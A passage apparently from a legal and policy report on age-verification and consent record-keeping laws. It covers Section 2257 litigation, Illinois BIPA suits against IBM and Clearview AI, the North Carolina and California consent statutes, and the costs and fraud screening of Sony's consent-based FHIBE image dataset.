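The plaintiffs proposed seven milder alternatives, and the government had to show that each was less effective than the law or at least as restrictive. The alternatives included relying on ordinary criminal law, exempting republishers, replacing prison sentences with fines, and requiring records only for performers who might be underage.

The trial judge kept primary producers' duty to check performers' ages. The judge reasoned that people show ID to board a plane or buy a drink, and that a producer has no other reliable way to know that a young performer is an adult. Republishers were different because they play no part in making the picture. The government argued that republishers' copies of the records helped officers trace an image to its source, but it had no evidence that a law limited to primary producers would protect children less well.

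The judge rejected compulsory record-keeping partly because producers had their own reasons to keep proof of age. Nearly all of them ask performers to sign a written release so that they can sell the work, and a release signed by a minor is not reliably binding. A producer who wants a valid release therefore has to check the performer's age. On this view, the release already served part of the purpose of the records the law required. The argument is weaker for careless producers, because it assumes that they care whether their contracts are valid.

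In a May 2018 opinion, the judge seemed willing to keep the labeling requirement if the Department of Justice wrote simpler rules. That August, the final order in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Sessions* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, struck it down along with the record-keeping requirements.

Both sides appealed, and Chagares (2020), writing for the Third Circuit, changed the result in both directions.

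| | August 2018 order | September 2020 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks by primary producers | Upheld | Invalid for the ten plaintiffs |
| Age checks by secondary producers | Struck down | Invalid for the ten plaintiffs, undecided for others |
| Records and labels | Struck down | Invalid for the ten plaintiffs |
| Criminal penalties | Allowed only for primary producers who fail to check ages | Not enforceable against the ten plaintiffs |
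| Claim that the whole law is overbroad | Rejected | Rejected |
| Who benefits | All producers | The ten plaintiffs |

The plaintiffs won the as-applied challenge because of their performers' ages. After the case returned to the trial court, the government had conceded that a child could realistically be mistaken for an adult only up to the age of 30, which was hard to dispute after Biro's testimony. The concession was part of a fallback request that, if the law could not survive whole, the judge exempt only the plaintiffs' images of people over 30. The trial judge refused because the statute has no such age limit and a court may not add one.

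Chagares drew a different conclusion from the government's concession that records for visibly older performers were unnecessary. He reasoned that a less restrictive law was therefore available and that Congress should have used it. The government again argued, as it had successfully in 2015, that keeping a few more records adds little work. This argument failed under strict scrutiny because the extra records protected nobody.

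The court relied on the proportion of each plaintiff's performers who were at least 30, which ranged from 40% for Levingston to 76% for Steinberg. There were no figures for Alper or Hymes, but the government had the burden of proof. The remedy was broader than this argument supported, because it exempted Levingston from the requirements for all models, including the 60% who were under 30, the group for whom the records were supposed to matter.

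The age-30 rule also works only if the performer is clearly visible. The government pointed out that the rule would not help with Dodson and Ross's gallery, whose pictures showed no faces. Chagares answered that the pair also made other films with recognisable performers over 30, which was enough for them to win. The court therefore did not decide whether someone who published only anonymous close-ups would qualify for the same exemption. The trial judge had thought such pictures supported the government's case, since viewers cannot tell from them whether the performer is young or old.

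The two trade associations did not benefit from the as-applied ruling. The Free Speech Coalition had about 800 members working in the adult industry, from directors to lighting technicians, and the photographers' association had about 400 who took explicit pictures. Whether the law was too restrictive depended on whom each member photographed, so the associations could not sue on behalf of all of them.

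The plaintiffs' argument that the law was overbroad also failed. Judge Chagares accepted that the law was unconstitutional for producers who showed only clearly mature adults and for couples exchanging private pictures, but these uses were few compared with the millions of pages that Dines had counted. The court also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the duties of secondary producers were unconstitutional, but the plaintiffs had not shown how many companies only republish images and never make them. The assumption did not decide the question for other republishers, who still have to keep records.

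The 2018 order had barred the government from enforcing the invalid provisions against any producer in the country, though it rejected the claim that the law was invalid for everyone. The appeals court vacated this nationwide injunction and limited relief to the ten plaintiffs. Most of them were artists or educators, and the court stressed that they were not "ordinary pornographers".

The two courts also disagreed about the penalties. The trial judge thought prison too harsh for bad paperwork and suggested administrative fines, like those for employers who fail to keep immigration records. Chagares held that a milder penalty would not reduce the restriction on speech, because producers would still have to keep the same records. Congress may choose the penalty for ignoring a duty if the duty itself is constitutional.

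### Why inspectors need a warrant

The plaintiffs won their widest victory under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In 2013 the trial judge objected only to surprise visits to private homes. Two years later, the appeals court held that all warrantless inspections of the plaintiffs' records were unconstitutional. In 2016 it extended that ruling to every producer, after the Supreme Court's decision in City of Los Angeles v. Patel.

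In Patel, the Supreme Court held that a city could not make hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand without first giving the owner a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. There is an exception for industries regulated so closely that their owners cannot expect much privacy, but the Supreme Court had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. The Third Circuit declined to add pornography, because anyone can make an explicit picture without a licence and the government could not turn the business into a closely regulated one merely by ordering inspections.

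Even in a closely regulated industry, the government must show that warrantless inspections are necessary. Surprise matters much less for ID copies indexed by every performer's name and every title than for a gun dealer's illegal stock, which the dealer could hide before inspectors arrive. The court relied on FBI agents' testimony about how hard the files were to forge, and on the fact that the agents had announced nearly one in three inspections in advance. The elaborate indexing that producers complained about helped them win, because it made the records difficult to fake at short notice.

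In a letter to Congress, the Department of Justice noted that producers still had to keep the records (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016). It said that it was drafting new rules and that a warrant system would not hamper effective inspections.

The 2018 order went further than the appeals court had in 2016. It permanently barred the government from enforcing both the inspection regulation and the part of the statute that requires producers to open their records "at all reasonable times". The government did not contest this part of the order on appeal, so it remained in force when the appeals court narrowed the rest. As worded, the injunction leaves little legal basis for routine inspections like those the Department was planning. Agents with evidence of a crime can still apply for an ordinary search warrant.

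### Two claims of victory

In a March 2021 letter, Acting Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar told Congress that the government would not ask the Supreme Court to review the case. She called the decision "largely favorable to the government" and its adverse consequences "extremely limited" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021). The law remained enforceable against the commercial pornography industry, where the risk to children was greatest, and only a small group of artists, educators and others was exempt.

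The Free Speech Coalition also claimed victory. It had persuaded the Third Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, ended warrantless inspections across the industry and freed ten of its co-plaintiffs from the law.

The Department's account is more accurate about what producers have to do. A studio that hires twenty-year-olds has the same duties as in 2009, and a magazine that reprints its pictures still needs copies of the IDs. The Coalition's claim is stronger on enforcement. Prosecutors seldom used the law even before the ruling. A Justice Department report listed three prosecutions for record-keeping violations between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. Without routine inspections, investigators are unlikely to discover missing records unless they are already looking into something else.

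Other producers whose performers are mostly over 30 could also cite the ruling in their own as-applied challenges within the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. But few small producers could afford the lawsuit needed to get an exemption.

### Age checks on visitors after 2025

In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the same trade association challenged a Texas law that requires a website to verify that each visitor is an adult if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

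In 2004 the Court applied strict scrutiny and blocked a federal law meant to keep sexual material from children online, because filtering software on home computers seemed less restrictive. In Paxton it applied intermediate scrutiny instead. The majority reasoned that states' power to keep material from children that is obscene for them includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adult visitors was only incidental. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law placed a content-based burden on speech that adults have a right to see.

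The Court did not rule on Section 2257, but the government could use the decision to defend it. Child pornography has no constitutional protection for any audience. If a state can demand proof of age from viewers to enforce a limit on what children see, Congress can arguably demand it from performers to enforce a ban on filming children. A court that accepted this argument would return to intermediate scrutiny, under which the law survived in 2015 despite the evidence about performers over 30.

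A good reply to that argument is that Texas was controlling children's access to material it may lawfully withhold from them. Section 2257 instead burdens the people who make explicit films, regardless of who watches, even though an explicit film of a forty-year-old is protected speech. Strict scrutiny still applies to the record-keeping requirements in the Third Circuit's territory until that court or the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

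Texas law also bars websites and their verification companies from keeping a visitor's identifying information after the check, while Section 2257 requires producers to keep a copy of the performer's ID for years. Paxton therefore supports the duty to check an ID more strongly than the duty to keep a copy.

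## State laws that require written consent from each person

Unlike Section 2257, several state laws require written consent from people in pictures or recordings, and some let those people sue if they did not give it. Legislators did not write these laws for AI training, but people whose photos ended up in face recognition datasets have sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Clearview AI under the Illinois law.

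### New York and the model release

Around 1900 a flour company printed about 25,000 posters with a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a teenager, without her consent. She sued, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that she had no right to stop the company. The ruling was unpopular, and in 1903 the state legislature made it a misdemeanour, and grounds for a lawsuit, to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. A parent or guardian signs for a minor. Photographers and advertisers began asking people to sign model releases, which photo archives still collect.

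A release under New York's written-consent law can be very hard to undo. When the actor Brooke Shields was ten, her mother signed unlimited releases for a set of photographs of her. Shields later tried to stop the photographer from selling them, but in 1983 the New York Court of Appeals held that she could not revoke the releases.

New York's law now covers voices as well as pictures. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, which sells computer-generated speech, for selling imitations of their voices made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes. In July 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan allowed their claims under the New York law to go ahead. The judge found too little detail in a separate claim that the training itself infringed copyright, and dismissed it. The New York law applies when a company makes commercial use of someone's likeness, so a developer who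 trains on a voice but never sells anything resembling it may not need the speaker's written consent.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act applies earlier, when a company first obtains the data. The legislature passed it in 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, raised the question of who would end up with the prints. Before a private company obtains someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, iris scan or scan of face geometry, it must:

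1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data;
2. state in writing the specific purpose and how long it will keep the data;
3. receive a written release from the person or their legal representative.

The company must also publish a deletion schedule. It may not sell the data, and in most cases it needs consent to pass the data on.

An Illinois release is closer than a model release to the consent record that ISO/IEC describe, because the notice has to state a purpose. A release for unlocking an office door would not cover training a face recognition model. But the law excludes photographs and applies only when someone measures the face in the photo. A developer who trains an image generator on family pictures without extracting face geometry could reasonably argue that it does not apply.

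In Illinois, people can sue a company that collects their biometric data without a written release. In a 2019 case about a theme park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that they do not have to show any further harm. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus legal fees.

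In 2023 the same court held that each scan was a separate violation, in a case against White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees used fingerprints to access its computer system. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The court suggested that the legislature look at the problem, and an amendment signed in August 2024 limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could recover at most $47.5 million for the collection of their fingerprints. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature counts as a written release. Federal trial judges then disagreed about whether the new limit applied to older scans.

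### IBM's dataset and the companies that downloaded it

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces to other researchers, a dataset meant to help developers build face recognition that made fewer mistakes on women and people with darker skin. IBM took about a million pictures from the same Yahoo release of Flickr photos that had supplied MegaFace, and added measurements of each face, such as the distances between features.

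The measurements exposed IBM to the Illinois law. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose Flickr pictures were in the dataset, sued in 2020. IBM argued that the law excludes photographs and anything derived from them. A federal judge in Chicago disagreed and let the main claims proceed, reasoning that the law covers face scans made from photos.

Vance and Janecyk also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset. Neither company had measured the faces, but the law forbids obtaining face scans without a release, even if someone else made them. In 2021 a federal judge in Seattle allowed the claim to go ahead. Under this reading of the law, each company that downloads such a dataset needs its own releases, much as each republisher of an explicit picture needs its own copies of the Section 2257 records.

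Microsoft and Amazon won anyway, in October 2022, because of where the downloads took place. Illinois laws normally apply only to events that happen mainly in Illinois. The companies' researchers had downloaded the dataset in other states, reviewed it, found it unsuitable for their work and never used it. The judge held that the plaintiffs lived in Illinois and uploaded to Flickr from there, but that this was not enough to connect the downloads to the state.

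Many developers can use that defence, since a research team can usually choose where to download a file. It would be weaker for a company that sold its product in Illinois. The court did not decide what would have happened if Microsoft or Amazon had trained a product on the faces.

A 2024 decision from the federal appeals court in San Francisco gives developers a second way to avoid the consent requirement. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook's software turned every face in a picture into a string of numbers to see whether it matched a user. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from total strangers. The appeals court disagreed, saying the law protects people who have no relationship with the company. Facebook still won, because the numbers it computed for people without accounts could not identify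 them.

The appeals court's reasoning is directly relevant to web-scraped datasets. At least under the Illinois law, the difficulty of finding people does not excuse a company from asking for their consent. But a developer may not have needed consent if its system cannot identify anyone from its face data.

### Clearview AI and the right to scan public photos

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from social networks and other public web pages, computed a faceprint for each face, and sold police and private customers a search engine that matched a new picture against the collection. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups representing domestic violence survivors, immigrants and sex workers sued the company in Illinois state court in 2020.

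Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its work because it was gathering and analysing information that anyone could see. In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson accepted that making faceprints involved some protected expression. But she applied intermediate scrutiny, because the Illinois law restricts scanning a face regardless of what the photo shows or what message the company wants to send. She found that the law passed, reasoning that a faceprint is not public just because the photo it could be extracted from is. She added that Clearview could continue its business if it obtained consent, and that it had caused its own difficulty by scanning billions of faces before checking whether that was legal.

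The Third Circuit applied strict scrutiny to Section 2257 because it singles out sexual images. A consent rule for all face scans avoids that problem. Meyerson's ruling, however, came from a trial court at an early stage of the case, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled in May 2022. Under the settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results. Residents had to send Clearview a photo to use the block.

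A federal judge in Chicago approved a separate settlement of private lawsuits against Clearview in March 2025. Clearview did not have enough cash to pay damages on the scale the law allows, so the people in its database, who had never agreed to be there, received a claim to 23% of the company's value. The claim was worth about $52 million at the valuation used in the settlement and would be worth more if the company grew. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected, partly because the deal did not stop Clearview from collecting faces.

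### Photos sold for training

In 2024 the chief executive of Photobucket, an old photo-sharing site, told Reuters that the company was negotiating to license its 13 billion photos and videos to AI developers as training data, for between five cents and a dollar per photo. That December, users filed a proposed class action in federal court in Colorado, relying partly on the Illinois law. They allege that Photobucket changed its terms to allow the sale of biometric data and treated customers who ignored its emails as having agreed.

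The proposed class includes people who never had a Photobucket account but appear in other people's uploads. Photobucket could not have a release from them, even if its customers agreed to one. If the Illinois law covers the sale, one such person could recover at least $1,000 over a photo that brought in a dollar or less. The law does not cover ordinary pictures without face measurements, so the claim depends on what Photobucket sells.

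### North Carolina's two consents

For sexual images, North Carolina requires consent to both the act and its publication. The legislature passed this requirement as part of House Bill 805 in July 2025, over the governor's veto. According to the North Carolina General Assembly's *H805* (2025), the consent rules took effect on December 1, 2025, and apply to acts or omissions "before, on, or after that date". The same bill restricted state funding for gender transition and defined sex in state law as biological. In *North Carolina HB 805* (2025), the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, attributed the veto to those parts and not to the consent rules.

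The North Carolina General Assembly's law *Prevent Sexual Exploitation of Women and Minors* applies to sexually oriented businesses and to websites with a substantial portion of material harmful to minors. Before publishing a sexual or intimate image, the operator must verify that every person in it was at least 18, agreed in writing to each sexual act, and agreed in writing to distribution of that specific image. Consent to an act does not count as consent to distribution, or vice versa.

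For a video of two people performing three acts, the operator needs evidence that each person consented to each act and to distribution, which makes eight consents in all. Each person must also sign a consent form that gives their name and date of birth. The form must state that the person is an adult, explain what coerced consent is, and say that the person may withdraw consent at any time. The operator also needs a government ID for each person with a photograph and signature. The name, date of birth and signature on the ID must match those on the form. Unlike Section 2257, the law accepts foreign IDs for images made in the United States.

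North Carolina's exception for performers whom no reasonable person could think were under 30 removes only the sentence on the form saying that the person is an adult. A sixty-year-old must still give a date of birth and show an ID. The exception therefore does little to answer the Third Circuit's objection to Section 2257, that records for visibly older performers protect no children. But the state has another reason to want those records, because older performers can also be filmed, or have their images published, without their consent.

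The form must include a date of birth but not a date of signing, and the law doesn't set how long the form must be kept. The ID must have a photograph, but the law doesn't expressly require the operator to compare it with the person in the video.

The operator must remove an image within 72 hours of a performer's request, "regardless of the age or consent of the performer". When someone else complains that a person did not consent, the operator has 72 hours to check its records and must remove the image if the records are incomplete. It must also take an image down temporarily whenever "any question arises" about a performer's consent. Once an image is removed, the operator must prevent anyone from uploading it again, even in edited form.

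After giving notice and waiting 24 hours, the state attorney general can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 a day for an image that breaks the rules. The penalty for failing to remove an image on request is up to $5,000 a day. A person who did not consent, or who withdrew consent, can sue the operator or the uploader for $10,000 per image per day, or for actual losses if those are greater. One image online for 30 days could therefore cost $300,000. An operator that reasonably relied on forged papers is not liable if it removes the image within 24 hours of learning they were forged.

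The adult industry's main complaint is about old contracts. The Free Speech Coalition's *NC Law Invalidating Model Contracts Takes Effect December 1* (2025) points out that a performer who signed a valid release and took the fee can still have the film removed years later. One performer can also remove a film that the others in it want to keep selling. The case for the rule is that coercion is hard to prove. A woman whose boyfriend forced her to sign has the same form as a willing performer, and a right to removal without giving reasons spares her from having to prove what happened. Letting producers recover part of the fee from performers who simply change their minds could preserve that protection with less damage to ordinary contracts.

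The definition of coerced consent is harder to defend because it includes consent obtained by "exploiting or leveraging" a person's economic circumstances. The Free Speech Coalition singled out this phrase in its criticism of the bill. Most people who perform for money need the money, and the law does not say when paying them becomes exploitation. No form could settle that question, so an operator can hold every document the law requires and still lack valid consent.

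Older films also pose a practical problem, because a release from 2005 is unlikely to include an explanation of coerced consent or separate evidence of agreement to each act. If the law applies to old material as broadly as its effective-date clause suggests, operators would have to find the performers and ask them to sign again, or take the films down. AI developers would face the same choice if a law required consent for photos they had already collected, but unlike film studios, they may never have known the names of the people shown.

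### California's sworn statement

California requires much less of the people pictured. Under AB 1705, the uploader must vouch for consent, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1705* (2026). The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Before posting sexually explicit content, the uploader must certify under penalty of perjury that everyone shown:

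- was an adult when the content was created;
- consented to being depicted;
- consents to the upload to that website.

The uploader must also provide contact details, which can be just an email address. The website must verify the address and keep the statement and contact details for at least seven years. It does not need to collect the names, signatures or IDs of the people shown. The statement records only the uploader's claim that those people agreed.

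The California law does not give the person shown a right to withdraw consent later, because it requires consent only at the time of the upload. An earlier version of the bill, as described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, required content to be removed within 48 hours of a complaint, but the final version has no removal deadline. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act separately requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

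The damages are much larger than in North Carolina. Someone harmed by an image they did not consent to can recover their actual losses or up to $75,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation. Each full day online counts as a separate violation, so an image left up for 30 days could bring up to $2.25 million in statutory damages. An uploader who knowingly lies faces a $1,000 fine under the law's penalty clause, though the legislature's lawyers also described the bill as expanding the crime of perjury.

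A website that doesn't obtain the sworn statement is presumed to have broken the law. Even with one, the website must use "ordinary care" to keep out images of people who did not consent. It could still lose in court if it accepted a statement despite an obvious warning, such as a title describing the video as a hidden-camera recording.

The law's definitions may undermine its consent requirement. A "depicted individual" means only someone who was a minor or did not consent, and "sexually explicit content" means content that shows a depicted individual. Read literally, the law requires uploaders to certify consent only for images of people who did not give it. Courts will probably reject this reading because it would make the certification useless, but a website's lawyers could still argue for it.

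Two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, objected that the law covers any website that "permits" users to upload explicit content, so it might apply to social networks that ban such content but miss some posts. They asked for an exemption for platforms that enforce a ban, but the legislature did not add one. *California AB 1705* (Silverstein, 2026) advises adult businesses that the law sets no minimum for a website's size or share of explicit content, and that an uploader can be a company, such as a studio delivering films to a website.

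The law could also affect AI companies because it covers realistic AI-generated nude images of real people. A site where users post pictures from an image generator may need sworn statements about anyone recognisable in them. A dataset host is more likely to be exempt, because the law excludes services that only provide cloud storage or file transfer. The exemption would be less certain if the host displayed previews of the images.

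### What the laws have changed so far

Companies have often responded to the Illinois law by keeping a product out of the state. Google withheld a feature that matched selfies with museum portraits, and Sony does not sell its face-recognising robot dog there. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its automatic photo tags, and in 2021 it announced that it would delete more than a billion face templates. The law clearly changed what these companies did, but there is far less evidence that a developer can collect releases from everyone in a large set of existing photos.

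The webcam company Stripchat now asks models in North Carolina to complete a consent form for each explicit photo or video, according to its *North Carolina Consent Law* (2026). It announced the form in April, four months after the law took effect, and said that many other platforms had yet to respond. The form shows that a platform can collect consent for each item on an ordinary upload page when the uploader is the person pictured. Stripchat described no step for anyone else in the video, and it offered the form only to models in North Carolina, although the law's text has no such limit.

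It is hard to tell whether other sites left the state over the consent rules. Pornhub had already blocked visitors from North Carolina in January 2024 because of a separate age-verification law. Ungovr's legal tracker *North Carolina* (2026) listed the consent law as still in force in July 2026.

California websites have until January to prepare. Silverstein, an adult industry lawyer, told XBIZ that established platforms might only need to modify their existing systems, while smaller ones could face a much heavier burden (*California Legislature Passes Stricter UGC Rules for Adult Sites*, 2026). Lawrence Walters, another industry lawyer, thought that sites might not need sworn statements for uploads from before 2027 but would still have to make sure the older images were lawful.

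Supporters reply that Pornhub already claims to have similar rules. In a letter backing the bill, the University of San Diego (2026) quoted the site's statement that uploaders must keep proof of identification, age and consent for every performer, and argued that AB 1705 requires the same things while setting baselines for how to do them. Pornhub tightened its rules under pressure in December 2020, after a New York Times column about videos of abused children on the site. It removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which were more than 10 million of its 13.5 million videos, or about three-quarters of the collection, even though the check covered only uploaders.

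Both states' laws could face free speech challenges. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1705 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) assumes that the First Amendment does not protect nonconsensual sexual images, and compares the sworn statement with the Texas age checks that the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton*. The committee's staff are less confident about applying the law to general platforms, which might delete lawful pictures of burlesque shows or Pride marches to avoid the paperwork. They found no clear precedent on whether a court would blame the law for those deletions or treat them as the platforms' own choice.

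The Committee also concluded that AB 1705 was probably compatible with Section 230, the federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts. It reasoned that AB 1705 penalises a website for its own failure to take basic precautions. Websites will presumably argue that the harm still comes from a user's post.

North Carolina's law is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than California's because it requires an ID from every adult, including those who want to stay anonymous, and forces the removal of lawful films whose performers once agreed to publication. California's sworn statement burdens speakers less. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee of Utah proposed federal record-keeping rules for pornography websites (McGrady, 2026, *Sen. Mike Lee Proposes Overhaul to Federal Record-Keeping Rules*).

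### Who vouches for consent, and how to fake it

The three modern laws rely on different people to vouch for consent.

| | Illinois | North Carolina | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches | The person whose face or voice the company records | Each person shown; the operator checks the papers | The uploader |
| Proof of identity | None | Government ID with photo and signature | A working email address for the uploader |
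| What the consent covers | A stated purpose and period | Each sexual act, and distribution of one image | Being depicted, and the upload |
| How long to keep the record | No period stated | No period stated | At least seven years |
| Right to withdraw | None stated | At any time | None |
| Maximum fixed damages to one person | $5,000 for collection | $300,000 for one image over 30 days | $2.25 million for one image over 30 days |

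California's record is the easiest to fake. A man who wants to post a video of a former girlfriend can open an email account and tick a box saying she consented. The threat of perjury may deter someone who can be traced, but an email address alone may not identify him. The record is still useful to her in court because it shows that the website asked about her consent and that he gave an answer she can prove was false.

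An Illinois release works well when the company deals with the person directly, as an employer does when it installs a fingerprint time clock. For an uploaded photo, the company needs a way to confirm that the signer is the person pictured. The law doesn't require an ID, so an account holder could sign for a friend and the release would look complete. This problem didn't arise in the IBM and Clearview cases because the companies had not collected releases from the people in the photos.

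The consent records North Carolina requires are the hardest to fake, because a forger needs an ID and a matching signature for each person shown. But the most likely forger is someone who knows the victim. A former partner may have a photo of the victim's driving licence and can copy the signature from it onto the form. An operator would catch this by calling the victim before publishing or asking her for a live selfie, but the law requires neither.

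These extra checks would also leave the operator with more sensitive data to lose in a breach. A stolen California file would expose uploaders' email addresses, but one from North Carolina would link performers' legal names and IDs to the sexual acts they agreed to.

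## Image datasets built with consent from every person shown

A developer who builds a dataset from scratch can ask people for consent before using their pictures, and so doesn't have to trace strangers in old photos. In November 2025 Sony AI released a dataset made this way, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which developers use to test whether computer vision systems work equally well for different people. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom signed consent forms. They compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets that researchers had used to test fairness. Only four datasets in the comparison mentioned consent from the people pictured, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

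### What the participants signed

Sony left recruitment to data vendors, companies that pay people online for photos and other small jobs. It considered ten vendors, gave six a trial and selected four, three of which supplied the images (Hutiri and Hoag, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, 2025). Before starting, each vendor had to send Sony its advertisements and its hourly pay rates for each country (Hutiri and Hoag, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, 2025). Sony barred vendors from rewarding participants for bringing in friends and from giving them more than technical help with signing up, because it did not want anyone to feel pressured or rush past the consent form.

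The invitation had to state the pay range and explain that Sony would publish participants' photos and personal details, but not their names. It also had to warn that strangers might misuse the photos, for example in deepfakes or political campaigns. Participants then signed an electronic form, and received a copy of it, that let Sony share images of their faces and bodies for stated purposes. Sony promised not to keep anyone's data for more than 20 years. The form covers most of what ISO/IEC ask for in a consent record, including a purpose, an expiry date and a way to withdraw.

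Participants had to be adults and could not live in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington all have biometric privacy laws. Although everyone signed a form, Sony apparently did not want to risk a dispute over whether the forms satisfied the Illinois law.

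Each photo could show one or two participants. If it also showed a bystander, Sony used an image-generating model to paint background over the whole person, and staff then checked the result by hand. Sony rejected face blurring because a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone. Sony also painted over licence plates and documents, and these changes together affected about 10% of the images. Several vision systems performed about as well on the altered photos as on the originals. Sony still has the unaltered files in private storage, so it probably still has images of the bystanders.

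### One participant, from invitation to withdrawal

Participants answer a vendor's invitation, pass a short English test, sign a consent form and upload photos, six on average. Photos can be years old if the participant took them with a digital device released in 2011 or later. Participants also sign a copyright agreement, and anyone else shown in a photo must sign a separate consent form. Participants then report their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and what they were doing in each photo.

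In Sony's published dataset, one woman's six photos are in a folder labeled with a number that neither Sony nor the vendor uses for her internally. Sony stores her name, email address and signed consent form separately. Other researchers can see that the photos show the same woman, but they can't inspect the form, so they have to trust Sony that it exists.

People who appear in Sony's dataset can later withdraw consent by email or through its website, and can ask Sony to delete one photo or all their data. Sony confirms their identity and aims to finish within 30 days. It deletes the photos and their labels, looks for replacements showing people of similar age and ancestry, and publishes a new version of the dataset. Participants who withdraw keep their pay. Sony numbered the main subject and the second person in a photo separately, so someone who appears in both roles may have two ID numbers,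 and Sony has to find both.

Sony AI's *Privacy Policy* of November 2025 required everyone who downloaded the dataset to give a name, an email address and an intended use. Sony cannot delete their copies itself, so when a participant withdraws, it emails all the downloaders to tell them to delete the old version, as their licence requires. This is a clear improvement on MegaFace, whose copies of Flickr photos nobody could recall. But Hutiri and Hoag write that Sony will not track how people use the dataset, so deletion depends on the downloaders' honesty. Removing a person's influence from a trained model is a separate and harder problem, and participants agreed that withdrawing would not affect research or software that others had already produced with their photos.

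In October 2026 Sony recalled every copy of FHIBE after moving the dataset to Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that the Mozilla Foundation set up to give dataset creators control over access. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended all earlier licences and required anyone who had downloaded the dataset to delete it. Those who still needed it had to register again on the new platform. It is hard to know how many people complied, and Sony now relies on Mozilla to tell it who has a copy.

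### What each consenting person cost

Sony paid its vendors nearly $308,500 for images. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, for a total of $758,500. That is about $383 for each of the 1,981 people, or about $74 for each of the 10,318 images.

| | Vendor payments only ($308,500) | With fixed costs ($758,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Per image collected (28,703) | $10.75 | $26.43 |
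| Per image published (10,318) | $29.90 | $73.51 |
| Per person in the dataset (1,981) | $155.73 | $382.89 |

These figures leave out the salaries of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years. One full-time engineer on $150,000 a year for two years would add $151 per person. However, the figures also include what Sony paid for detailed labels and for an unusually varied group of people, and Xiang and colleagues do not give a separate price for the consent forms.

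For comparison, they cite GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 images without human subjects, which cost $1.08 an image, also excluding researchers' time. The Department of Justice estimated that Section 2257 records would cost $1.20 a picture, but it assumed that the performer was already in the studio. At Sony's $383 a person, consent from the 672,057 people in MegaFace would cost about $257 million. A bigger project would spread the fixed costs over more people, and counting only the vendor payments, at $156 a person, the total falls to about $105 million. Neither total includes the cost of finding the people in MegaFace, because Sony's participants had volunteered.

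The cost per published image is high partly because Sony discarded almost two-thirds of what it bought. It rejected 6,868 images for poor quality or for not meeting its instructions, and another 5,855 for problems with the consent or copyright forms. Problems with the forms ruled out more than a quarter of the images that had passed the first check, even though professional vendors had collected the forms from people who wanted to take part. Consent forms for a web-scraped dataset would probably have at least as many faults.

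### Whether the signer is the person pictured

Some participants in Sony's dataset may have uploaded pictures of other people to collect the fee, which no consent form could prevent. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images showing 1,718 people, which left 2,017 people in the dataset.

Staff first searched the web for pictures matching the participants' photos. If they found one of a person's photos online, they removed all of that person's photos from the dataset, which eliminated 70 people. Of the search software's matches, 62% were false alarms, often because two photos showed the same landmark. Staff then looked for other warning signs, such as a landmark in the background that contradicted where the participant claimed to be.

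To estimate how many doubtful cases remained, the team searched more thoroughly for 400 of the 2,017 people, chosen at random. It found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online and removed those 14 people. At the same rate, about 57 of the other 1,617 would have pictures online. Many people post their own photos, so these figures are not counts of impostors. The search would also miss anyone who stole a picture from a private account.

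The pay may have attracted fraud. Vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, and higher minimum wages in rich countries gave participants a reason to lie about where they lived. Xiang and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation, but the images they removed more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

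Sony could have required a passport, as Section 2257 does, but would then have had to protect thousands of identity documents. Recording each participant live would have been less burdensome. Sony accepted old photos because it wanted natural, varied scenes, but this made impostors harder to catch.

### Meta's recorded conversations

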